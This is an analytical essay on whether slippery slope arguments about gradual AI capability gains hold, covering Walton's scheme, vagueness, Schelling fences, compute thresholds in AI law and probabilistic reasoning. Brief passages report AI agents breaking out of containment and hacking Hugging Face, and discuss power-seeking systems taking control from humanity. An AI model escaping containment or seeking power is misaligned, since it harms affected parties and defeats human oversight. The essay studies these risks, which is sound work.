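# Slippery slope arguments about gradual gains in AI capability: when they hold and when they fail

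## What a slippery slope argument claims

Someone who makes a slippery slope argument objects to a first step on the ground that it leads, through further steps, to a bad outcome. They usually grant that the first step itself is harmless, or even attractive. Philosophers have studied these arguments mostly in medical ethics and law, in disputes over euthanasia, genetic engineering and free speech. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), some people fear that small gains in what AI systems can do will end in a system nobody can control, while others fear that small rules on AI will end in regulation that stops useful work.

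Anthropic's releases illustrate the fear about AI systems. An AI model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from large amounts of data. Its capability is what it can do when it tries, regardless of what its makers permit or what it is inclined to do. Anthropic has published a series of estimates of the risk that its models will cause catastrophe by acting harmfully on their own. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put that risk at "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models in use that summer. The following February, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating, and in April it rated Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". A system card is the test report a developer publishes with a model. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still put the risk from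 the company's most capable general-access model at very low. Anthropic raised its rating in a risk report in August, and on 1 September its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 repeated the new rating, "low rather than very low".

A critic can make a slippery slope argument about Anthropic's series of models. Anthropic judged each model safe enough to deploy, and capability rose over the series. If the company continues this way, the critic argues, some later model will seem only a small step beyond its predecessor but will not be safe. The critic concludes that Anthropic should stop now.

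The ratings alone don't establish that. Anthropic attributes the August change to its own increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which is different from finding that a new model is more dangerous than an old one. The steps also weren't all small. The news outlet Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that an unreleased internal model called Model 2 did not bring a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

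### The argument, the slide and the ordinary warning

In a slippery slope event, someone takes a first step, further steps follow, and the end state arrives. In a slippery slope argument, someone predicts such a slide and gives the prediction as a reason not to take the first step. Either can occur without the other. People slide into debt without being warned, and a warning can be sound even if the listener heeds it and no slide happens. Hinton (2020) adds in *Slippery Slopes Revisited* that merely calling something a slippery slope is not an argument.

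The plain argument from bad consequences, which says that one should not do something because it will have bad results, is harder to distinguish from a slippery slope. Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, illustrates the difference with two objections to legal cannabis from Corner, Hahn and Oaksford. One objection is that more people would get lung disease, which is an ordinary warning. The other is that attitudes to harder drugs would soften until heroin became legal too, which is a slippery slope because the harm comes through further decisions. Similarly, "this model could help a criminal write malicious software" is an ordinary warning about a release, while "this release makes a more dangerous one likely next year" is the start of a slope.

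Whether an argument is a slippery slope depends more on the need for further decisions than on the length of the chain. In *Slippery Slope Arguments by Douglas Walton*, a review of an earlier book by Walton, van der Burg (1993) considers a factory that dumps contaminated waste in a stream. The poison passes into a river, then into fish and drinking water. This long chain contains only one decision, to allow the dumping. Van der Burg therefore wants the steps to be actions by the same person, group or institution that are similar in relevant respects. An insult that starts a vendetta fails this test, because each side is reacting to the other. A strict reading would also exclude a race in which one AI company's release prompts its rival's. That seems too narrow, since competition is one of the likelier reasons AI developers might find it hard to stop.

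### Walton's scheme

Walton's scheme has two roles, an agent who is considering a step and a critic who warns against it. The critic needs six premises. In Walton's example, a fellow student has offered Alice, the agent, a free sample of heroin, and her father, Bob, is the critic. The table compares Bob's argument with the one about AI releases, using A0 for the first step and An for the end state.

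| Premise | What it asserts | Bob's argument to Alice | The AI release argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | The agent is considering A0 | Alice is considering one dose | A developer is considering a slightly stronger model |
| Sequential | A0 would lead to A1, A1 to A2, and so on to An | One dose makes another very likely | Each release leads to a stronger one |
| Indeterminacy | The sequence contains a gray zone, Ax to Ay, whose ends nobody can fix | Some people become addicted quickly, others slowly | No test shows which release is the last that the developer could refuse to follow with another |
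| Control | The agent can stop until some point in the gray zone | At first Alice can stop | The developer can still hold a model back |
| Loss of control | Past that point the agent must go on to An | An addict cannot stop | Rivals, customers and the developer's own reliance on its models rule out stopping |
| Catastrophic outcome | An is a catastrophe to avoid | Ruined health, a lost career, perhaps death | A system that does great harm and that nobody can shut down |

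The conclusion is that the agent should not take A0.

A driver is whatever makes the next step more likely once the agent has taken the previous one. Walton's examples include precedent, public acceptance and habit, and a single slope can have several drivers. Pleasure drives Alice's early doses, and withdrawal, which is much stronger, drives the later ones. The gray zone is the part of the slope where it is unclear whether she has passed the point of lost control, and Walton thinks this is what makes the slope slippery. At first Alice can truthfully say that she could stop whenever she liked, but this becomes false at some dose she has no way of identifying.

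The AI argument has decent support for some of these premises and little for others. The gray zone is plausible. Axios quotes Anthropic's August risk report as less confident about Model 2 than earlier reports were about earlier models, because the company's most concrete tests no longer register gains in capability. Another possible driver is that Anthropic's staff use Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, which could bring the next model sooner, though the September system card judged the acceleration from Mythos 5.1 to be in line with existing trends. But companies still seem able to hold models back. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and the same article reports that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The critic therefore has to predict that companies will lose this control, and that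 prediction needs its own evidence.

The term "loss of control" is also ambiguous. In Walton's scheme, it means that the agent can no longer stop the sequence of steps. In discussions of AI, it usually means that people can no longer control a machine. Either can happen without the other, so proving one is not enough to establish the other. A developer might find it commercially impossible to stop releasing models, even if every model did as its users asked. Or a developer that was free to stop at any time might release a single model that escaped its control.

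### Objections to the form

Walton concedes that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to find an example in the literature that meets all the requirements of a reasonable slippery slope argument, so he made one up. Most published examples give only the first step and the end state. For example, opponents of Britain's 2015 decision to allow babies with genetic material from three people called it the first step towards designer babies. They didn't identify a gray zone or a point at which control would be lost, and Walton judges that their argument fails as it stands.

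Hinton thinks that the heroin example fails too. An addict's later doses are not decisions she would defend with reasons, so her case is like the polluted stream. He also doubts that typical slippery slope arguments have a gray zone. People who use them against same-sex marriage or abortion object to what the first step already concedes, not to a later loss of control. If Alice could safely stop after one dose, it is unclear why she should refuse the first. Walton replies that losing control at the very first step is a separate and optional worry, but this doesn't really answer the objection. A better reply is that Alice cannot see where the gray zone starts, so planning to stop at any later point is a gamble. That reply weakens as the safe stretch before the gray zone gets longer, and a developer that has already made several harmless releases will say that its own safe stretch is long.

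Hinton's replacement leaves out the gray zone. In it, the critic claims that accepting a proposal means breaking a principle, and that without the principle nobody can argue against worse proposals later. Suppose a developer has a rule against releasing any model whose abilities its tests cannot measure. Once the developer has broken the rule, it can hardly invoke that rule against the next model. Hinton would then ask whether the rule was really in force, and whether it was the only defence. Often the rule would not be the only defence, since the developer could still refuse to release the next model because of something it had seen the model do. The scheme is clear, but it covers only slopes where accepting one step removes the reason for refusing the next, and most worries about AI are about one step causing another.

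LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, goes further and recommends avoiding these arguments in moral and political debate, though he accepts that some are cogent. In his version, an action is permissible on its face, but a series of small analogous steps will probably lead from it to something immoral, so the action is probably immoral too. He thinks that such arguments tend to be vague, that people fall for them more readily than for other bad arguments, and that one can always make the same point with another, usually better, argument. Someone who opposes a speed limit of 90 miles an hour can point to what happened to road deaths when the limit rose from 55 to 65. A counsellor who tells a recovering alcoholic to refuse a single drink can cite the man's history. A slippery slope argument adds nothing to evidence of this kind, and it plays on fear if the evidence is missing.

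LaFollette complains that slippery slope arguments have historically mostly protected the status quo. He cites a preacher who argued in 1846 against freeing American slaves because a Black man might then become governor. The preacher reasonably predicted that one change would lead to others, but he was wrong to call the end state bad. The complaint doesn't fit arguments against the next AI release as well, because the status quo in AI is a stronger model every few months, and opposing a release means asking for change. It fits better when someone opposes a first AI rule for fear of the rules that might follow. LaFollette's demand for evidence applies equally to both arguments and is hard to reject. A good way to meet it is to work out which claim the evidence should support.

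### Three claims in one sentence

"Each harmless step leads to a dangerous whole" can mean that no sharp line divides safe from dangerous, that each step makes the next more likely, or that the steps cause harm only in combination. People often mean all three at once, but each claim needs different evidence.

The vagueness claim is that a series of gradual gains has no clear line to mark where the important change happens. It comes from the ancient sorites paradox, in which taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. The evidence for it concerns concepts and measurement. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. This is fair evidence that the boundary is hard to place, but it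 has no bearing on whether a stronger model is coming.

Causation is the claim that one step makes the next more likely, either by lowering its cost or through another of the mechanisms described by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh. Showing that one step followed another is not enough, because both may have a common cause. In Van der Burg's example, if infanticide became more acceptable after informed consent in medicine did, a broader rise in respect for autonomy might explain both. Successive AI models could similarly all result from growing investment and better chips, in which case cancelling one release would do little to prevent the next. The critic therefore has to compare what happens with what would have happened without the step, and internal use of a model is relevant only to the extent that it brings the successor sooner.

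Composition is the claim that many small effects add up to a serious harm. LaFollette's example is a lawn that survives one person walking across it but not ten thousand. He refuses to call this a slippery slope because no walker need influence any other. The philosopher Kasirzadeh makes this kind of claim about AI in her accumulative hypothesis. She proposes that smaller disruptions build up and weaken a society's resilience until a triggering event causes irreversible collapse. Supporting this hypothesis requires showing how the disruptions interact, not just listing them.

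The same question arises inside a single system. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on the results. A component skill is an ability that is one part of a larger task, such as finding a file or writing one function. Searching a disk, recognising a password, logging in to another computer and copying files are all useful skills in any office, but an agent that combines them in the right order could steal data. Testing each skill separately could miss this, so a test of the whole task would be needed.

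A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, shows how easily these claims can be confused. It criticizes judging a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing systems already pose. The post argues that a developer can make any increase acceptable by approaching it in smaller steps, and that if ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%. This arithmetic only adds up separate increases. It holds even if the companies ignore each other, so it cannot show that one release causes another. It also leaves unclear whether the 10% is an absolute or a relative increase. Adding ten percentage points of catastrophe risk in a month would be appalling, but a 10% increase in a risk of one in a thousand makes it 1.1 in a thousand. Whether that matters depends on how long the increases go on and whether there is a threshold effect, a level beyond which small additions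 start to change a great deal.

An argument can therefore succeed on one claim and fail on another. No sharp line separates a safe driving speed from a dangerous one, yet driving at 50 today does not make anyone more likely to drive at 51 tomorrow. Conversely, a model might speed up the building of its successor even if the danger ahead had a sharp boundary, such as whether a system can copy itself to another computer without help. Similarly, rebutting one claim does not rebut the others. If a regulator banned every model past a precise weapons threshold, that would answer the point about vagueness for that danger. But ten companies could still each release a model just short of the threshold, and the ban would not settle whether the ten together were more dangerous than one.

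## Whether the lack of a sharp line proves anything

The vagueness claim is the oldest part of a slippery slope argument. In *The Argument of the Beard*, Walton (1996) traces the sorites paradox behind it to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. A paradox of this kind is a valid argument with premises that look true and an absurd conclusion.

To apply it to AI, imagine a row of systems numbered from 0 to 1,000,000. System 0 is a spam filter. System 1,000,000 can break into any computer network, and nobody can shut it down. Each system is more capable than the one before it by an amount too small to notice.

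1. System 0 is harmless.
2. If any system in the row is harmless, the next one is harmless too, because so tiny a gain cannot make a harmless system dangerous.
3. Therefore system 1,000,000 is harmless.

Getting to the conclusion takes a million uses of premise 2. The argument works just as well from the other end:

1. System 1,000,000 is dangerous.
2. If any system in the row is dangerous, the one before it is dangerous too, because so tiny a loss cannot make a dangerous system harmless.
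3. Therefore system 0, the spam filter, is dangerous.

If "dangerous" just means "not harmless", premise 2 makes the same claim in both arguments, namely that a harmless system is never immediately followed by a dangerous one. So a developer who defends each release because it barely differs from the last has no answer to a critic who condemns the spam filter by the same reasoning. Since system 0 is plainly harmless and system 1,000,000 plainly isn't, premise 2 must be false.

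Opponents of regulation can make the same mistake. They can argue that a rule for the ten largest AI companies hardly differs from a rule for the eleven largest, and so on down to a student with a laptop. Walton reprints a textbook argument about the US Post Office, that a government that carries letters may as well run power stations, then telephone lines, then steel mills and farms, because there is "no logical stopping-place". The federal government has carried letters since the eighteenth century. It did go into electric power, as the argument predicted, but it didn't take over the country's farms, even without a logical stopping place.

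### What is wrong with the repeated premise

Premise 2 is hard to give up because the alternative also seems absurd. If the row starts with a harmless system and ends with a dangerous one, then by ordinary logic some harmless system stands right next to a dangerous one. System 412,306 might be harmless and system 412,307 dangerous, although nobody could tell them apart. The main theories of vagueness treat this result differently.

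According to the epistemic theory, the sharp line exists but nobody can know where it is. Timothy Williamson, its best-known defender, argues that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but through so many small facts that nobody can trace how. A correct guess about a system close to the boundary would only be luck. On this theory, Premise 2 is false at exactly one step. Critics usually object that it is hard to see how ordinary talk about harm could be precise enough to pick out one system in a million.

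Supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, starts from the many acceptable ways of making "harmless" precise. One might put the last harmless system at 400,000 and another at 450,000. A sentence is true if it is true on all of these, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Premise 2 is false because each way of drawing the line makes it fail somewhere. But "system 420,000 is harmless" is neither true nor false, because it is false if the line is at 400,000 and true if the line is at 450,000. The theory has the awkward result that it is true that some system is the last harmless one, but not true of any particular system.

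Degree theories allow sentences to be partly true. Suppose that "system *n* is harmless" has a truth value of 1 for the spam filter and falls by one millionth at each step, reaching 0 at the end of the row. In the logician Jan Łukasiewicz's version, "if A, then B" is wholly true when B is at least as true as A. Otherwise, its truth value is 1 minus the difference between them. Each use of premise 2 is therefore 0.999999 true. A single use lowers the truth value of the conclusion by only a millionth, but a million uses lower it from 1 to 0. This explains well why the premise is so tempting, but the exact values seem arbitrary. Nobody can say why system 420,000 should be harmless to degree 0.58 and not 0.57.

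Assessing the arguments about AI doesn't require choosing between these theories, because all three deny that premise 2 is wholly true and preserve the difference between the two ends of the row. The psychologist Robert Thouless, whose 1930 account Walton considers the clearest, described the error as using continuous variation to deny a real difference. He also described how people exploit it in debate. Someone who says that thirty hairs make a beard invites ridicule, because twenty-nine hairs look much the same. A safety researcher who names the exact test score at which a model becomes dangerous is open to the same ridicule, and an opponent who demands the number may be hoping for that. Asking for precision is often reasonable, as Walton says, but failing to provide it doesn't refute the claim that some models are dangerous.

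The opposite error is just as easy to make. Walton cites a textbook case in which someone argues that a loaf is stale because it isn't perfectly fresh, and fresh and stale bread differ only in degree. A critic of AI makes the same error if she calls a model dangerous because its developer can't show that it is perfectly safe.

A vague boundary is also different from an unknown one. Whether a system "could meaningfully help" someone build a weapon depends partly on what counts as meaningful help, which no experiment will settle. Whether it can copy itself to another computer without assistance is a question of fact that more testing helps to answer, and a tiny gain in capability might make the difference between failure and success at that task. Adding one grain of sand never makes such a clear difference to a heap, so premise 2 is weaker for AI than for heaps.

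The lack of a sharp line therefore justifies neither alarm nor reassurance by itself. Stopping well before the unclear cases needs a further reason, such as that a catastrophe would do far more harm than a delay, and carrying on needs evidence about the next model. Walton's slippery slope also involves a loss of control in the gray zone, which only facts about the people taking the steps can establish.

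### Lines that people will keep to

Somebody still has to decide where to stop. Walton borrows a good answer from another textbook writer, Fearnside, who points out that laws set many arbitrary ages, including those for starting school, driving, voting and running for the Senate. No principle makes 17 the correct driving age instead of 16. The number is arbitrary only in the sense that people chose it for convenience, and that doesn't make it unfair. Similarly, a university that limits a class to 60 students can acknowledge that a 61st would do no harm and still turn that student away.

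In his 1985 essay "Which Slopes Are Slippery?", Bernard Williams distinguished between whether such a line is reasonable and whether it is effective. A line is reasonable if there is a decent argument for it, and effective if people can hold to it, given their psychology and their society. A line can have either quality without the other. A taboo may stop people even though no one can justify it, while a carefully argued exception may collapse as soon as people under pressure start to interpret it. Williams also distinguished slopes that people fear because something horrible lies at the bottom from those to which they object only because any stopping place would be arbitrary. Choosing a number and keeping to it answers the objection about arbitrariness, but it answers the fear of a horrible result only if the line is effective.

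Embryo research is an example of a line that lasted. In 1990 the British Parliament forbade scientists to grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than fourteen days. There were biological reasons for choosing roughly that stage, but none that justified choosing day fourteen over day fifteen. Researchers kept to the limit for more than thirty years. It helped that anyone could count the days, that breaking the rule was a crime, and that for most of this period scientists couldn't keep embryos alive that long. The last point is a reason to be cautious about the example, since researchers could easily respect a limit they weren't able to cross.

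Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), a post on LessWrong, explains why a line might need this kind of support. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will make him 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he could do a lot of good with the money and would still be no danger to anyone with 99% of his pacifism. He then gets the same offer again and again. The original Gandhi might be willing to take five pills and no more, but the Gandhi who decides about the sixth has only 95% of the original's pacifism and would be content with 90%. At 90% he would be content with 85%. If each Gandhi accepts a slightly less pacifist successor, the last one is a murderer, which the original would have refused to become at any price.

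Alexander suggests that Gandhi commit himself to a limit before taking the first pill. He could give his most valued possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who cannot communicate often coordinate on an option that stands out, which people now call a Schelling point. A Schelling fence is a Schelling point that people commit in advance to defend. Alexander also gives the example of a man playing a computer game the night before work. Midnight makes a good fence because it is a round number. Ten more minutes will always seem worth it, so at midnight he has to see the choice as stopping now or probably playing until morning.

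The friend matters more in the story than the number five. By the fifth pill Gandhi wants to move the fence to ten, and he could give the same reasons for ten that he once gave for five. A fence is likely to fail when it is needed if only the person it restrains can enforce it. An AI company that sets its own limit, and can revise that limit as its next model approaches it, is in much the same position unless outsiders can penalize the company for the revision.

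Groups can also use fences to coordinate. Alexander imagines a country with fifty-one small religions, each with 1% of the population, and an atheist 49% that wants to ban them all. Together the religions have a majority, so they are safe as long as they all defend one another. If they let the atheists ban three of them, the remaining 48% can no longer protect themselves. Even for believers who dislike some of the other religions, "no bans on religion" is a better fence than "no bans on respectable religions", because they would never agree on which religions are respectable.

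Crossing one fence doesn't always lead to crossing more, though. Alexander notes that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without much trouble, and he suggests that the exception has become a fence of its own, protected by tradition or by being so obviously a special case. This counts against Hinton's version of the slippery slope, in which breaking a principle removes the defence against worse proposals, because people sometimes adopt the principle with one exception.

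### Compute thresholds as a test case

The clearest numerical lines in AI law concern training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models above 10^26, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a LessWrong post, the California law requires developers of such models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

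By Williams's two standards, these lines look fairly good. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, which is a decent argument for using compute, though not for preferring 10^26 to 0.9 × 10^26. The lines also have a good chance of being effective. Like midnight, they are round numbers and easy to remember, and a developer can estimate its compute, but not a test score, before training starts. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. If other states also copy the number, it will stand out even more, and any one state will find it harder to change.

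But a sharp line that everyone respects can still fail to separate what it was meant to separate. In December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, which put them under California's line. Some of those models had advanced the frontier of capability. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that many used "considerably less", and reports its clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Better training methods were enough to bring the models under the line without any need for evasion.

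The statement covers most Claude models, but not all. Replying to backslashN, another user, Vladimir Nesov, points out that the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. Anthropic therefore probably still counts as a frontier developer under SB 53, since one model above the line is enough. The duties that apply to each frontier model don't cover its smaller ones, however. The line would fail more seriously if a newcomer built equally capable models without ever training one above 10^26. The statement also doesn't give the number of Claude models that fell below the European line, which is ten times lower.

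Nesov's guesses illustrate how quickly a fixed threshold for training compute can become outdated. He supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that improvements in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. If so, a developer could build a model as good as Fable 5.0 with 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold. Another improvement of the same size would reduce the compute needed to a third of the threshold. The capability of models below the threshold would keep rising without anyone deciding to change the law, whereas Gandhi had to decide to take the sixth pill.

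### Changing the line or the measure

One reply is that lawmakers can use a better measure. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and better predictions mean a lower loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, who wasn't sure this was the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Loss reflects at least some of those gains, since a developer that gets better predictions from the same compute gets a lower loss.

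A limit on pretraining loss also has a gap because, as Kaplan points out, that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the same loss, GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149, in large part because of reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have treated the two models the same. It would also give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Lorica notes has its own alignment problems. Using loss together with California's compute count would leave a smaller gap than using either alone, because the compute count includes reinforcement learning and loss reflects efficiency.

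Westover and Sheffield (2026) face a similar problem in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, which tries to define the uses of computing power that a slowdown should restrict. They accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They want a definition that experts can apply without much argument and that still works when companies relabel what they do. They would rather restrict some harmless work than exempt work that speeds up AI, and they would drop some of their exemptions if those proved too hard to judge. In Williams's terms, they give up some reasonableness to make the line more effective, which seems right when the people it restricts have a lot of money at stake.

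Legislators could also keep compute as the measure and revise the number. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend its threshold and designate a model below it as a systemic risk. A developer whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model poses no such risk. In California, a draft of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation, according to a State Assembly analysis. The final law instead has a state department recommend changes each year and leaves the decision to the legislature. A separate proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, uses a threshold of 10^26 "or the adjusted threshold" that a commission would set, and adds a requirement about what a company's systems can do.

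Regulators can revise a threshold to keep it from going out of date, but allowing revisions also makes it easier to move under pressure. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold. Yet as computing gets cheaper, a lower threshold will also cover more and smaller companies, which is what opponents of regulation fear will follow from a first rule. A company about to cross the threshold will want to raise it. The best protection against both pressures is probably to state in advance what would justify a change, such as a measured gain in efficiency, and to have someone other than the regulated companies decide.

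Capability tests come closer to measuring what the law is meant to regulate, and California may be moving towards them. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state's November recommendations include baseline standards for all AI companies and independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. Testers would still have to choose a pass mark on a scale with no natural break, but Fearnside's example of the driving age shows that this alone is no objection. The practical difficulties are more serious. A developer can't test a model before training it, and Anthropic has found that its most concrete tests no longer register gains. Compute is therefore still useful for deciding in advance which models to test first, provided that a low figure doesn't exempt a model from testing.

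Drawing the line at actual harm doesn't remove the problem either. SB 53 has a separate threshold for which incidents a company must report. This year OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident didn't meet the threshold.

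## How likely the end state is after the first step

When nobody can rely on a limit to hold, the case against a first step depends on a forecast of how much that step changes the chance of the end state. Critics usually argue only that disaster will probably follow the step. That isn't enough, because disaster might be just as probable if nobody takes it.

Suppose that a step would bring a benefit *B* and that the end state would do a harm *H*, measured in the same units. Let *p*₁ be the chance of the end state if the agent takes the step, and *p*₀ the chance if the agent refuses. On average, taking the step is worth *B* − *p*₁*H* and refusing it is worth −*p*₀*H*. The agent should therefore refuse if

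(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H* > *B*

In words, the increase in the chance of the end state, multiplied by the harm, has to exceed the benefit forgone.

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford applied this kind of reasoning to slippery slopes in a 2007 paper on informal argument. Their Bayesian approach represents beliefs as probabilities and assesses how much an argument should change them. On this approach, some slippery slope arguments are strong and others weak, depending on the probabilities and harms in each case. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, express the probability as the chance of the end state given the first step, which is *p*₁ alone. Decision theory also requires *p*₀, because the agent is comparing taking the first step with not taking it.

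Suppose a developer's new model would bring a benefit of 50, and the end state would do a harm of 1,000. The developer puts the chance of the end state at 0.90 if it releases the model and 0.88 if it doesn't, because rivals are about to release similar models. Release therefore adds an expected harm of 0.02 times 1,000, or 20. That is less than the benefit of 50, so the argument against release fails even though the end state is very likely. Using only the 0.90 would give an expected harm of 900 and make the case against release seem overwhelming.

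A second developer is far ahead of everyone else, and its release would raise the chance of the same end state from 0.01 to 0.08. The increase of 0.07 gives an expected harm of 70, so this developer should hold its model back, even though the end state is less than a tenth as likely as in the first case. The first developer still has good reason to worry about a 0.88 chance of the end state, but cancelling one release would do little to lower it, so it would do better to seek an agreement that also binds its rivals.

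This difference resembles marginal risk, but the two aren't always equal. A model might add almost nothing to what people can do with existing models and still raise *p*₁ by making a more dangerous successor more likely. A step can also bring the end state forward without making it more likely in the long run. If a release moves a catastrophe from 2045 to 2040, the difference is zero under the rule as written, so anyone who uses the rule should either specify a date by which the end state would occur or count the five lost years as a harm in themselves.

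The same test applies to arguments against a first AI rule. Suppose opponents fear that a duty to report incidents will lead to a licensing system that shuts out small companies. If a serious accident would lead to licensing anyway, *p*₀ (the chance of licensing without the reporting duty) is already substantial. If reporting makes such an accident less likely, *p*₁ (the chance of licensing with the duty) could be lower than *p*₀, and people who fear licensing would then have a reason to support the duty.

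The argument can work even if the slide is improbable. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Rizzo and Whitman (2003) claim only that one decision makes the next more likely, and a small increase is enough if the harm is large. But the rule can become useless when the harm is very large. If *H* is a million times *B*, an increase of two in a million justifies refusing, and nobody can estimate so small a difference. Refusing might also raise the chance of harm by as much, for example by leaving the field to a less careful company. So the critic needs at least some evidence that the first step makes the harm more likely rather than less.

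### Why long chains look weak

The usual complaint about slippery slope arguments is that they have too many steps. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people and language models judge fallacies, includes a textbook definition in which the connection becomes "more and more improbable" with each step. In the example, a parent keeps a child locked in a closet and argues that the child, once out, would want to roam the house and then the neighbourhood, where a stranger would kidnap her.

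If the end state requires ten further steps, and each independently has a 0.9 chance of happening, the chance of all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. With a chance of 0.8 per step, it is about 0.11. The same calculation applies to an AI agent that has to get many steps right in a row. A critic who finds every step very likely may not notice that the end state probably won't happen. The closet argument would fail even with a short chain, however, because a tiny reduction in the risk of kidnapping can't justify the certain and terrible harm of locking up a child.

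This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose there are two kinds of world, and nobody knows which one this is. In half of the possible worlds, companies are under such commercial pressure that each step has a chance of 0.99. In the other half caution is common, and each step has a chance of 0.5. Each step then has an overall chance of 0.745, and multiplying ten of those together gives about 0.05. But the true chance of all ten steps is

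½ × 0.99¹⁰ + ½ × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.452 + 0.0005 ≈ 0.45

which is more than eight times as high.

The mistake is using 0.745 for every step. Each step that happens makes it more likely that this is a high-pressure world. After the first step, that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.66, so the chance of the second step is 0.83. The chance rises to 0.89 for the third step, 0.93 for the fourth and 0.99 by the tenth. Multiplying these rising numbers gives the correct 0.45. Someone who defends a slippery slope argument can therefore admit that every step is uncertain and still think the end state fairly likely, provided that the steps share a common cause.

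A common cause can also weaken the argument, because it may raise *p*₀ almost as much as *p*₁. The pressure that makes the later steps follow could also lead another developer to take the first one. In the example, suppose that if one developer refuses the first step, another takes it with probability 0.95 in a high-pressure world and 0.2 in a cautious one. Then *p*₀ is 0.43 and *p*₁ is 0.45, a difference of about 0.02. If nobody else could take the first step, the difference would be 0.45. So a critic who attributes the slide to industry-wide pressure makes the end state look more likely, but may give any one company little reason to stop.

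### The multiple-stage fallacy

In a 2016 Facebook post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, warned against multiplying probabilities too freely. In what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, someone lists the stages that must happen before an outcome, assigns a probability to each, and multiplies them to get a small number. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

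Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate in August 2015 might have been reasonable. He objects to Silver's 50% for the last stages, which should have assumed that Trump had already won the earlier ones. People who make this error often also overlook other routes to the outcome, so they treat a stage as necessary when it isn't. They also often avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so adding stages can push almost any estimate towards zero.

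Yudkowsky goes too far in recommending that people never reason this way. His worst example was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that he had made each figure conditional on everything before it going right, and that he knew of no other route to revival worth counting. He conceded that it is hard to properly imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened. But he pointed out that people often use the method to estimate how many potential customers will buy something, and that it does much better there than guessing the total. This is good evidence for the method when someone can count how many customers pass each stage, but weaker evidence for a forecast about cryonics or AI, where there is nothing to count.

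### Carlsmith's six premises

The dispute has mattered most for an estimate of catastrophic risk from AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking, and that make plans and understand how power would help them. He broke the path from such systems to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave much higher probabilities in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

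| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
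| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 100% |
| All six | about 5% | about 69% |

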